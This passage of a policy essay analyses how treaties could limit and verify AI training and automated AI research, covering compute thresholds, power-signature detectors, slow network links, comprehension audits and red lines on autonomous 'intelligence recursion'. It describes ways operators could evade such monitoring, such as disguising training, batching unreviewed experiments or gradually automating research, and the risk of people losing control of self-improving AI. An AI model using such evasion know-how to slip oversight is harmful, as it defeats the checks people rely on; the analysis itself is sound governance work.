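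Re-running the declared work won't reproduce its results exactly, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that uses checksums to confirm the recorded data but accepts small numerical differences in the results. Re-running still confirms only that the declared work happened, and the chips might have done something else in the time that the logs leave out.

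Power measurements can help with that without access to the company's code. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software used only the current to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the weights, a step that probably depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Some attempts to disguise training lowered the detection rate, but they also slowed the training by 28% to 69%.

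Kimpson ran a similar detector continuously. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the same rate on 100,000 chips would mean about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would do better to look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, which a large run would cause. The detector also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work for comparison, and it can fail unnoticed if the operator corrupts that recording. Power readings don't show which run a chip is working on, so they are most useful at sites where the operator has promised to do no training.

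Another approach is to make large runs impractical by slowing the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each pod and slow ones between pods. In a large run, different groups of chips process different text and must keep combining their adjustments to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, each round of adjustments means sending two terabytes, which takes about 11 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second. If the run needed 500,000 rounds, sending the data would take ten years. By contrast, a pod serving 10,000 customers at 50 tokens a second each would send only about two megabytes of text a second.

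However, engineers are working on ways to train with less communication. If combining the adjustments once every hundred rounds worked well enough, training would take a little over five weeks instead of ten years. Slow links could also prevent a pod from serving customers who want images or video.

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, of how long each method would take to develop.

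| Method | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Under 1 year | Misses undeclared chips |
| Location signals from chips | 2–4 years | A stolen key can fake a location |
| Logs of chip use | Under 1 year | The company writes them, and they contain its secrets |
| Re-running samples | 1–5 years | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Power signatures | Under 2 years | Needs honest recordings of permitted work |
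| Slow links between pods | Under 1 year | Better distributed training could defeat them |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | 2–5 years | Needs mass production of new hardware |
| Adding up chip time | Under 1 year | Chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so the totals don't match |

Chips designed only for inference would spare inspectors much of this work. But *Summary*, an update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a determined state might train AI on the specialised inference chips now on sale.

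Two years after those estimates, engineers are testing some of the methods on a few racks of equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of H200s, with taps on the network cables. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps only on a cluster's links to the outside world. These taps would help stop a company from smuggling out the results of secret work, but they wouldn't directly prevent the work.

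Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-center computing were not verifiable in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme for verifying them would require special-purpose devices in data centers and a separate data center that all sides had verified and could use for confidential checks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached a similar conclusion about rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months. They propose combining technical methods (security features in chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters) with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, so that a violator would have to defeat all of these at once. They expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need little preparation,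 but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on people inside data centers. Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful about this, because inspectors who can read the code and watch the machines need less new technology. Barnett notes that if the parties trusted none of the monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but nobody could use the chips for other work either.

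### The limits in a draft treaty and two state laws

The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers sets far lower limits than the specimen rule. The table shows how soon the example run would reach each limit.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | What happens above it | When the example run reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored training | 10^22 | The developer needs approval and monitoring | After 4 minutes |
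| MIRI draft, post-training | 10^23 | Prohibited | Does not apply to pretraining |
| MIRI draft, all training | 10^24 | Prohibited | After 7 hours |
| Specimen scale rule | 10^26 | Prohibited without a licence | On day 29 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | The developer has transparency duties | On day 29 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a secret run on an unmonitored cluster would be too slow to be worthwhile.

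MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Their main limit is below the size of training runs that companies have already completed, such as those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by their estimate) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, also by their estimate). People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

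At a large site, a low limit is harder to verify than a high one. A 1% error in the example site's yearly accounts is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is an eighth of a 10^26 limit but more than twelve times a 10^24 limit. To enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 there, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip time, or rely on slow links or a ban on all training at the site.

MIRI's draft also connects scale to purpose by stating that unauthorised AI development that violates its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". UNSCOM inferred a purpose from Iraq's 39 tons of growth medium by comparing that amount with what hospitals needed, whereas the draft assumes a purpose without any such comparison. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove intent, but the assumption will often be false, since a company might break the limit only to build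 a better chatbot.

The American laws don't prohibit any training. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the training into stages. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models.

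The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same limit, counting rule and revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act exempts universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, so officials may still have to ask what some models are for.

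### How a fixed limit drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor g each year, a limit of T that is meant to keep a certain ability out of reach must fall after t years to

T / g^t

With g = 3, a limit of 10^26 FLOP must fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If it stays at 10^26, a developer can comply and still train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing when the treaty began.

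*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a considerably higher best guess for g of about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The estimate covers post-training as well as pretraining.

| Yearly factor g | Limit after 1 year (FLOP) | Limit after 2 years (FLOP) | Until 16 H100s could do the equivalent run in 90 days |
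|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 11 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 50 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 1.9 years |

As training methods improve, the same capabilities can be reached with less compute, so a limit on training size has to fall over time. Under Epoch AI's best guess of the rate of improvement, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, within two years. A little over a year after that, clusters small enough to escape monitoring under the draft could do the prohibited training. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

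Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the top of the range. The estimates differ partly because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and because models soon get nearly perfect scores on the tests researchers use to compare them over time.

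Treating g as constant is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computing in larger runs. These were the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for larger runs, a limit on size would also slow algorithmic progress, so the limit would erode more slowly than past trends suggest.

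But Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and some of that data comes from stronger models. One small language model kept 97% of a larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute by learning from the larger model's output. Developers under a treaty could still train new models on the output of existing ones.

Lowering the limit every year would be politically difficult. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the computing used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. With g at 10, the limit would fall tenfold each year, so the gap between the computing companies wanted to use and what the treaty allowed would grow by a factor of about 50 a year.

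California's law provides for a yearly review, but with a different goal. Officials must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest runs grow, that goal favours a higher limit, whereas a treaty meant to keep a particular ability out of reach needs a lower one. The two governments would have to agree on which goal they wanted before they could agree on a formula.

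### Ability that doesn't come from pretraining

The size of the pretraining run matters less when developers put more effort into post-training. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Under a limit on pretraining alone, GPT-4.5 would have been treated as the greater concern. California and MIRI both count reinforcement learning as training, which is sensible but makes training compute harder to count.

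Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training that rewards a model's better attempts at a problem, and generating those attempts is inference. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to each problem and the developer trains only on the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the answers are equally long, generating them takes 64 operations per weight for every 6 used in training, so 91% of the computing would look like serving customers. An inspector who counted only the computing used to adjust the weights would underestimate the run's size more than tenfold.

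Slow links between pods would also do less to prevent this kind of training, because the pods that generate the answers mostly exchange text with the rest of the site and receive new weights only occasionally. Inspectors would have to find out what happened to the answers after the model generated them.

More inference can also make a finished model more capable without further training. When an engineer in the example starts using the office assistant to improve the company's training code on June 16, the scale rule imposes no new limit. If the site's chips achieved a tenth of their rated speed, they could run about 100,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, each writing 50 tokens a second. The copies could all do AI research without adding to the size of the training run. Barnett suggests that if dangerous uses need that much inference, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors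 already monitor. That would help inspectors find the chips, but they would still need a rule about what the chips may be used for.

### A warning sign that costs secrets

Daley concludes that a compute threshold governs "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". In Daley's example, the United States and China must declare any run above a certain size in advance and let monitors watch it. Both can keep developing AI, but neither can surprise the other with a large secret run. Daley thinks they might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join.

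Daley is right about a limit like 10^26, which leaves companies free to improve their models in other ways. A limit of 10^24 would be more than a warning, because it would stop developers from repeating the training runs behind some existing models. It would hold back capability for a time, though it would not measure it. How long it held capability back would depend mostly on g, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

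Daley also argues that better monitoring would make spying easier. It could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and details of the chips and their connections could show a rival how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban exploited the doubts that limited access left. They pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects similar arguments over how small a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect.

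How much monitoring reveals depends on the method. Slow links between pods expose the network's layout, but inspectors don't have to see any code. Re-running samples requires the code, data and weights, even if inspectors receive only a verdict. The secrecy problem also gets worse as the limit falls, because inspectors have to account for more of the chip time. At the example site, they would have to account for about 92% of it under a limit of 10^26 and more than 99.9% under a limit of 10^24. Lowering the limit to keep it useful as training methods improve therefore makes the inspections harder for governments to accept.

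### Three runs of the same size

Suppose three companies each train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. One wants to analyse medical scans and patient records, another wants a chatbot, and the third wants an automated AI researcher. Each run takes 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector applying the scale rule would reach the same finding about all three. The inspector wouldn't have to read anyone's plans, and no company could escape the rule by misstating its model's purpose. But the rule would delay the medical model as much as the automated researcher. It also wouldn't catch a fourth company that used 10^25 FLOP to train a small model specialised in AI research.

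Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors can verify that a run stayed under a limit on operations without knowing whether that limit addresses the concern behind it. The specimen rule leaves this problem to whoever issues the licences. The size of a run determines which companies must apply, but size is no reason to approve the medical model and refuse the automated researcher. Officials would have to consider what each model could do, what it was for, or how the company would use it. MIRI's draft avoids these questions by prohibiting all runs above 10^24 FLOP, including the medical company's.

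## Restricting the use of AI systems to do AI research

A medical model and an automated researcher may look alike during training, but people use them differently afterwards. An activity rule regulates that use. Under this rule, the company in the example run may train and sell its office assistant. The rule applies on June 16, when an engineer first uses the assistant to improve the company's training code.

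Using an AI system to do AI research happens on a particular day and on particular chips. It probably leaves behind an instruction, a long series of replies, code changes and a charge to a computing budget, whereas a plan to do it may leave no record. Use is therefore easier to check than the other things people mean by a training run's purpose. A rule on use also covers a company that changes its plans after training, though inspectors have to keep watching for as long as the weights exist.

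The idea predates the current proposals. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, called for a rule that AI systems must not copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and take part. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such approval is useless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work.

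### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues define an "intelligence recursion" as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace, which in theory equals the labour of a million researchers. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They expect people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

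An inspector enforcing this red line would have to find a large group of AI agents doing AI research, and then show that no people were directing them. At the speeds assumed earlier for the example site, each copy of the assistant takes up about one chip, so 10,000 copies would occupy a tenth of the site's chips. Power readings could show that those chips were doing inference, but could not distinguish research from serving customers, which is also inference. To find out whether people were directing the work, the inspector would need records of who gave the instructions, who read the results and who chose the next experiment.

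Current practice has not reached this line. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

But a company could automate much more of its research without crossing the line. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work. On Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic used, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. That share could rise to nearly 100%, and the research would still not be fully autonomous as long as a person kept approving the results.

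### Thresholds that would redirect chips and staff

IFP proposes limits that could apply before full autonomy. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, or making AI safer and society more resilient. IFP doesn't think that automation justifies such measures yet, but it wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare guidelines in case that changes.

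IFP also lists information that companies should publish, some of which would help an inspector, such as how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, and how often people review or intervene in each type of task. However, its example thresholds mostly concern results, such as a set rate of improvement in models or an AI's discovery of an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. Inspectors could verify these without observing the research, but only after it had succeeded.

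Rewarding safety work would also require inspectors to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable. In a footnote, IFP considers a rule that would permit reinforcement learning only if it is "aimed at increasing AI model alignment", meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, but concedes that this "may be impossible to verify in principle". Such a rule would make purpose the basis for an exemption, as it was for radars that tracked objects in space.

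AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from August 2026, recommends that companies devote at least 70% of their computing to inference for outside customers and 25% to safety research. They would publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to judge whether the research was really about safety, because a company that used the computing set aside for it to make its models more capable would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

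At the example site, the company would have 5,000 chips left to use as it liked. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the example run. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers using the other chips were really independent of the company. A customer could also generate training data with the model and send it back to the company, so AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

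Recent events at OpenAI support specifying where the chips should go. In August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI reports that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A rule that only restricts one kind of research may therefore shift chips to another kind.

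### Banning the research, whoever does it

*Article VIII* of MIRI's draft treaty restricts certain research whether people or AI systems do it, so inspectors would not have to measure autonomy. It covers better methods of creating frontier models, training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, alternatives to machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, and countries would have to monitor controlled activities. The body could change the categories as the technology changed.

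Under *Article IX*, inspectors could interview people who had worked in restricted fields and track their whereabouts and employers. They could also place auditors inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". The treaty's drafters therefore expect that distinguishing restricted research from other research will sometimes require on-site inspection.

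*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so monitoring them might be manageable at first. But once AI systems can do the research, a violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. However, reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

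The ban covers a great deal of ordinary engineering, which avoids questions about purpose and autonomy. Its first category includes improvements to the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". A new training method that made the office assistant cheaper to run could fall under this category, even if the company only wanted to lower its prices.

### What inspectors could watch

Scher describes 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research, without taking a position on which research to restrict. For companies that have declared themselves to inspectors, Scher favours automated checks. One AI system would review a company's code for signs of forbidden research, and other software would examine the instructions and replies in every inference job. The company might also have to register its research plans in advance.

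These checks would work well for the events of June 16. The inference monitor could flag the engineer's instruction, and the code review could flag the assistant's change to the training program. If the company had not registered such a project, the inspectors would have found a violation regardless of the engineer's explanation.

AI companies already screen their inference for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the screening covered everything would be much harder. OpenAI has used software to sort its researchers' use of agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. But OpenAI wanted the sorting to be accurate, whereas a company trying to evade a treaty would have reason to disguise its instructions to its agents.

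Amodo gives a narrower example, in which inspectors might verify that the model running on certain chips, perhaps for internal AI research, has passed agreed tests. They could re-run a sample of the work with the approved weights and compare the results. That would show which model was doing the research, but not what the research was or whether a person was directing it.

This kind of check would suit another AI Futures Project proposal, which would let companies use a model for AI research only once nine months had passed since it finished training. The company could sell its assistant from June 15 but couldn't use it for AI research until about the following March. Inspectors could apply the rule using the model's checksum and the date it finished training, without measuring its autonomy. They would still have to decide which tasks counted as AI research. The treaty would also have to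 specify whether a small update to the weights restarted the nine months.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. That many chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the people running a secret project would probably want to use a large, monitored site eventually. Inspectors there could check each training program for methods they had not seen before.

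Scher relies mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

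### The same code for a customer and for the next model

Suppose a bank asks the office assistant to speed up the program that trains its model for predicting loan defaults, and an engineer at the AI company asks for the same help with the program that will train the assistant's successor. Both requests read "make this training program faster without changing its results", and both produce similar code. Software that checks only the text can't distinguish them. If the rule forbids both, the bank loses a tool it pays for, and if it allows both, the company can continue automating its research.

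Inspectors can learn more by tracing who requested the code and where it was used. Account records would show which request came from the bank, and the company's code history would show whether the other change went into its next training run. Neither check requires guessing at a motive, which is an advantage over a purpose rule.

The company could respond by having a friendly firm rent the assistant, use it to find better training methods and sell the results back. A ban on buying AI-generated data would cover part of this trade, but a training method may be simple enough for one engineer to explain to another by phone. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the next training run, but they would still have to establish whether a person or an AI had invented them.

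### Counting the experiments that nobody reviewed

Any rule that limits autonomous research also needs a way to measure it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following automation and its effects. These include how companies divide their computing, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems may do without human approval. They recommend combining the metrics because none of them tracks automation perfectly. A treaty based on just one might say:

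> In any month, no more than half of a developer's AI research may consist of experiments that no person reviewed before they began.

Suppose the company's research in July looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Experiments | Number | Share of research chip time | Did a person review them first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 80% | Yes |
| Small, designed by people | 900 | 2% | Yes |
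| Small, designed and started by AI | 9,000 | 18% | No |

The experiments that nobody reviewed made up 90% of the total but used only 18% of the chip time. The company therefore breaks the rule if inspectors count experiments, but complies easily if they measure chip time.

The count is easy to manipulate. If the company groups the 9,000 small experiments into nine batches and calls each batch one experiment, the unreviewed share falls below 1%. Chip time is harder to manipulate, but it gives little weight to small experiments that may matter a great deal. About half of the innovations that Scher mentions needed less capacity than eight H100s, which make up 0.008% of the example site.

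The company could also comply by reviewing every experiment. At one minute each, the 9,000 small ones would take 150 hours, or about a month's work for one employee. At an hour each, they would take a month's work from more than 50 employees. Inspectors could check how long the reviewers spent and how often they rejected a proposal, but a low rejection rate might just mean that the AI was proposing good experiments.

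The "comprehension audits" proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would be a better test of whether people are still in charge. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design, code and process without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's right to release its work. If a tenth of a company's projects would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would take about three months and 1,000 hours of the auditors' time.

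These audits would expose a reviewer who approved experiments without reading them. But a company could still pass every audit while AI chose the direction of its research, because people can understand decisions they didn't make. The audits would also be awkward between rivals, because a Chinese inspector would ask American researchers to explain their newest methods in detail, or vice versa.

### Whether the red line has to be precise

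Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk of an intelligence explosion. The July figures illustrate the problem, since a company could stay within a precise limit on chip time while AI made most of the company's discoveries.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects on similar grounds to using intelligence recursion as a red line. For deterrence to work, a rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is. Abecassis thinks recursion is unsuitable because permitted work, such as autonomous software development, is already so close to what the line is meant to prevent. A state could also reach that point by "salami slicing", automating a little more research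 each month without taking a step large enough to justify sabotage.

Abecassis also finds MAIM's plan for inspections circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would prefer limits that are easier to monitor, such as those on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, and accepts that these would delay some of AI's benefits.

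Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation of AIs without people is a clear enough case, and that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Laws also work with undefined words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague, but expect continuing talks to make the line clearer. If the talks failed, a state would learn from early, mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

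Their examples do show that a vague threat can deter, but governments might disagree about whether automated research was happening at all. If an attack shut down the power grid, everyone would know, and governments would argue only about how serious it was. "Reasonable" works in law because a court can settle what it means, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey. Companies also benefit each time they automate more of their research, so they have a constant incentive to move closer to the line.

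A government may be able to decide when to issue a warning without a precise definition, but an inspector reporting whether the company complied in July needs to know whether the limit applies to the 90% or the 18%.

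## The rules compared on the same cases, and combined

The four specimen rules fail on different training runs, which is easiest to see by applying them all to the same five cases. In all five, the treaty exists to stop AI systems from doing AI research without human direction, no developer has a licence, and inspectors know all the facts, which is an optimistic assumption.

- The product run is the example run, and the company only ever sells the resulting office assistant. It never uses the assistant for its own research.
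- The diverted run is identical until some time after the launch, when the company moves 30% of the site's chips to automated AI research.
- The small research model takes a tenth of the computing, about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company trains it to do AI research and lets it work unsupervised.
- The biology model takes as much computing as the example run but learns only from genetic and protein sequences. It can't write a program.
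- The safety run is also the size of the example run. The company truthfully declares it as safety research, and AI agents then use the model in experiments that no person approves. One of the results also makes the next assistant more capable.

In the table, "cleared" means that the rule rightly leaves a harmless case alone.

| Case | Should the treaty stop it? | Purpose rule | Capability rule | Scale rule | Activity rule |
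|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product run | No | Cleared | Falsely flagged | Falsely flagged | Cleared |
| Diverted run | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Small research model | Yes | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Biology model | No | Cleared | Cleared | Falsely flagged | Cleared |
| Safety run | Yes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The activity rule makes no errors on these cases, but it benefits most from the assumption that inspectors know the facts. In practice, they would have to monitor every site indefinitely. A company could train the small research model in 90 days on 10,000 chips, at a site that inspectors enforcing the scale rule would largely ignore. The activity rule would also miss the safety run if an employee spent a minute approving each experiment.

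The scale rule catches both the diverted run and the product run, because both pass 10^26 FLOP on March 29, before either company has a finished model to divert. The diversion itself would not break the rule, because 30,000 chips perform only about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The company's AI agents could even train a successor on them and stay just under the limit. The capability rule can't distinguish the two runs either, because the weights are the same.

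The purpose rule catches the small research model because the company has no customers to point to. If it also sold the model as a coding tool, the rule would probably miss it. The biology model is the one case in which inspectors could reliably clear a run on purpose. Nobody who wanted an automated AI researcher would train it on protein sequences, and this is the kind of proof that Tschantz and colleagues thought an auditor could give. But inspectors could get the same answer by asking the finished model to fix a bug. (A government worried about engineered diseases might still want to stop the biology model, but it would need a different test.)

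Governments could reasonably disagree about the safety run. Anthropic's experiment with AI agents shows why safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. A method that lets a weak model supervise a stronger one could make the stronger one safer. It would probably also help a company train models on tasks that people can't grade, which would make the models more capable.

### Scale first, then capability, then purpose

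Governments could use the rules in sequence, so that each covers some of the others' errors. A combined rule might read:

> A developer shall declare any training run above 10^25 FLOP before it begins. If the model passes the research test, the developer may sell it but may not let it do AI research unsupervised, unless the developer proves that the work is solely safety research.

The combined rule uses scale to determine who must declare their training, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules use amounts of chemicals to determine which plants must declare their work. Limits then depend on capability, and purpose matters only at the end, as grounds for an exemption.

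All five developers would have to declare their runs, including the developer of the small research model, because the limit is a tenth of the one in the specimen scale rule. The biology model would fail the research test, and its developer could then do as it liked. The company behind the product run could sell its assistant, but inspectors would monitor how it used the model, which would give them a chance of catching the diverted run. The company behind the safety run would have to ask for the exemption.

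The sequence reserves the most intrusive inspections for a few developers. Suppose developers declare 40 runs a year, ten of the models pass the research test, and two developers ask for the exemption (all three figures are invented). Inspectors would count chips and test models for all 40, monitor the use of ten, and read the research plans of two. But under the lower limit, inspectors could ignore only sites with fewer than about 1,290 H100s, compared with 12,900 under a limit of 10^26.

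A violator also has more chances to escape, because it only needs to evade one stage. If the declaration stage brings in 95% of forbidden runs, the research test identifies 80% of those, and monitoring catches 70% of the runs identified, inspectors catch 53% of forbidden runs, compared with 70% if they monitored every model. In return, there are fewer false alarms. If half of permitted models pass the research test and monitoring wrongly flags 5% of those, the false-alarm rate is 2.5%, compared with 5% if inspectors monitored every model.

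### Who has to prove what

In the earlier example of 40 runs, one of them forbidden, the outcome depends heavily on the burden of proof. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors stop a run only if they show that it is more likely than not to be forbidden. A run that the better inspectors flag has only a 17% chance of being forbidden, so they can't stop any. If the developer instead has to show that the chance is below 1%, the 35 or so runs that the same inspectors clear meet the standard, because their chance is 0.6%, but the 4.7 that they flag do not. Once the violator imitates a commercial run, however, even a cleared run has a 2.4% chance of being forbidden, so all 40 developers fail.

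Shifting the burden of proof from inspectors to developers adds no information by itself, and when the evidence is poor it replaces missed violations with false alarms. But it changes what developers do. Developers gain by keeping few records when inspectors have to prove a violation, whereas missing records count against them when they have to prove compliance. They then also have a reason to offer evidence that a violator would find hard to copy, for example by keeping the finished model away from its training code.

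The shift also means that only developers that want the exemption have to reveal their research plans. A developer that cares more about secrecy can accept the limits instead.

Developers can rarely prove that they have only one purpose, as Tschantz and colleagues argued, so an exemption needs conditions about conduct, such as where the model runs and who approves the experiments. Even then, each exemption gives developers something new to aim for:

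- An exemption for commercial products would admit almost every large run. The ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars gave the Soviet Union its cover story for Krasnoyarsk in much the same way.
- If other sciences are exempt, a company can call a general model a chemistry model and say that it needs all that computer code to analyse experiments.
- An exemption for safety research lets the safety run through. Making the company publish its results would reduce its advantage, but would also hand the gain in capability to everyone else.
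- If testing before release is exempt, a company can keep a model in "testing" for months while its own staff use it.

### How the EU moved from purpose to computing

The European Union's AI Act has gone through most of these choices. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on April 21, 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission adapted the draft's system of checks from product safety law. The draft therefore treated an AI system as having an obvious purpose, as a toaster does. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, criticised the draft for relying heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which helped determine whether the system counted as high-risk.

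The final law still uses the phrase "intended purpose", which *Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Officials can easily check purpose by reading these documents, but the provider decides what to write in them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to the law.

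General-purpose AI did not fit the original scheme. France, which then chaired the EU's council of governments, proposed covering systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", according to *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). This test was broader but still depended on the provider's intention. The European Parliament then added duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. In *The European Union's Regulatory Challenge*, Lanamäki, Väyrynen and Vainionpää (2024) followed the negotiations up to the Parliament's vote in June 2023. They found that the launch of ChatGPT had complicated the negotiations and that some purposes of such models emerge only during use.

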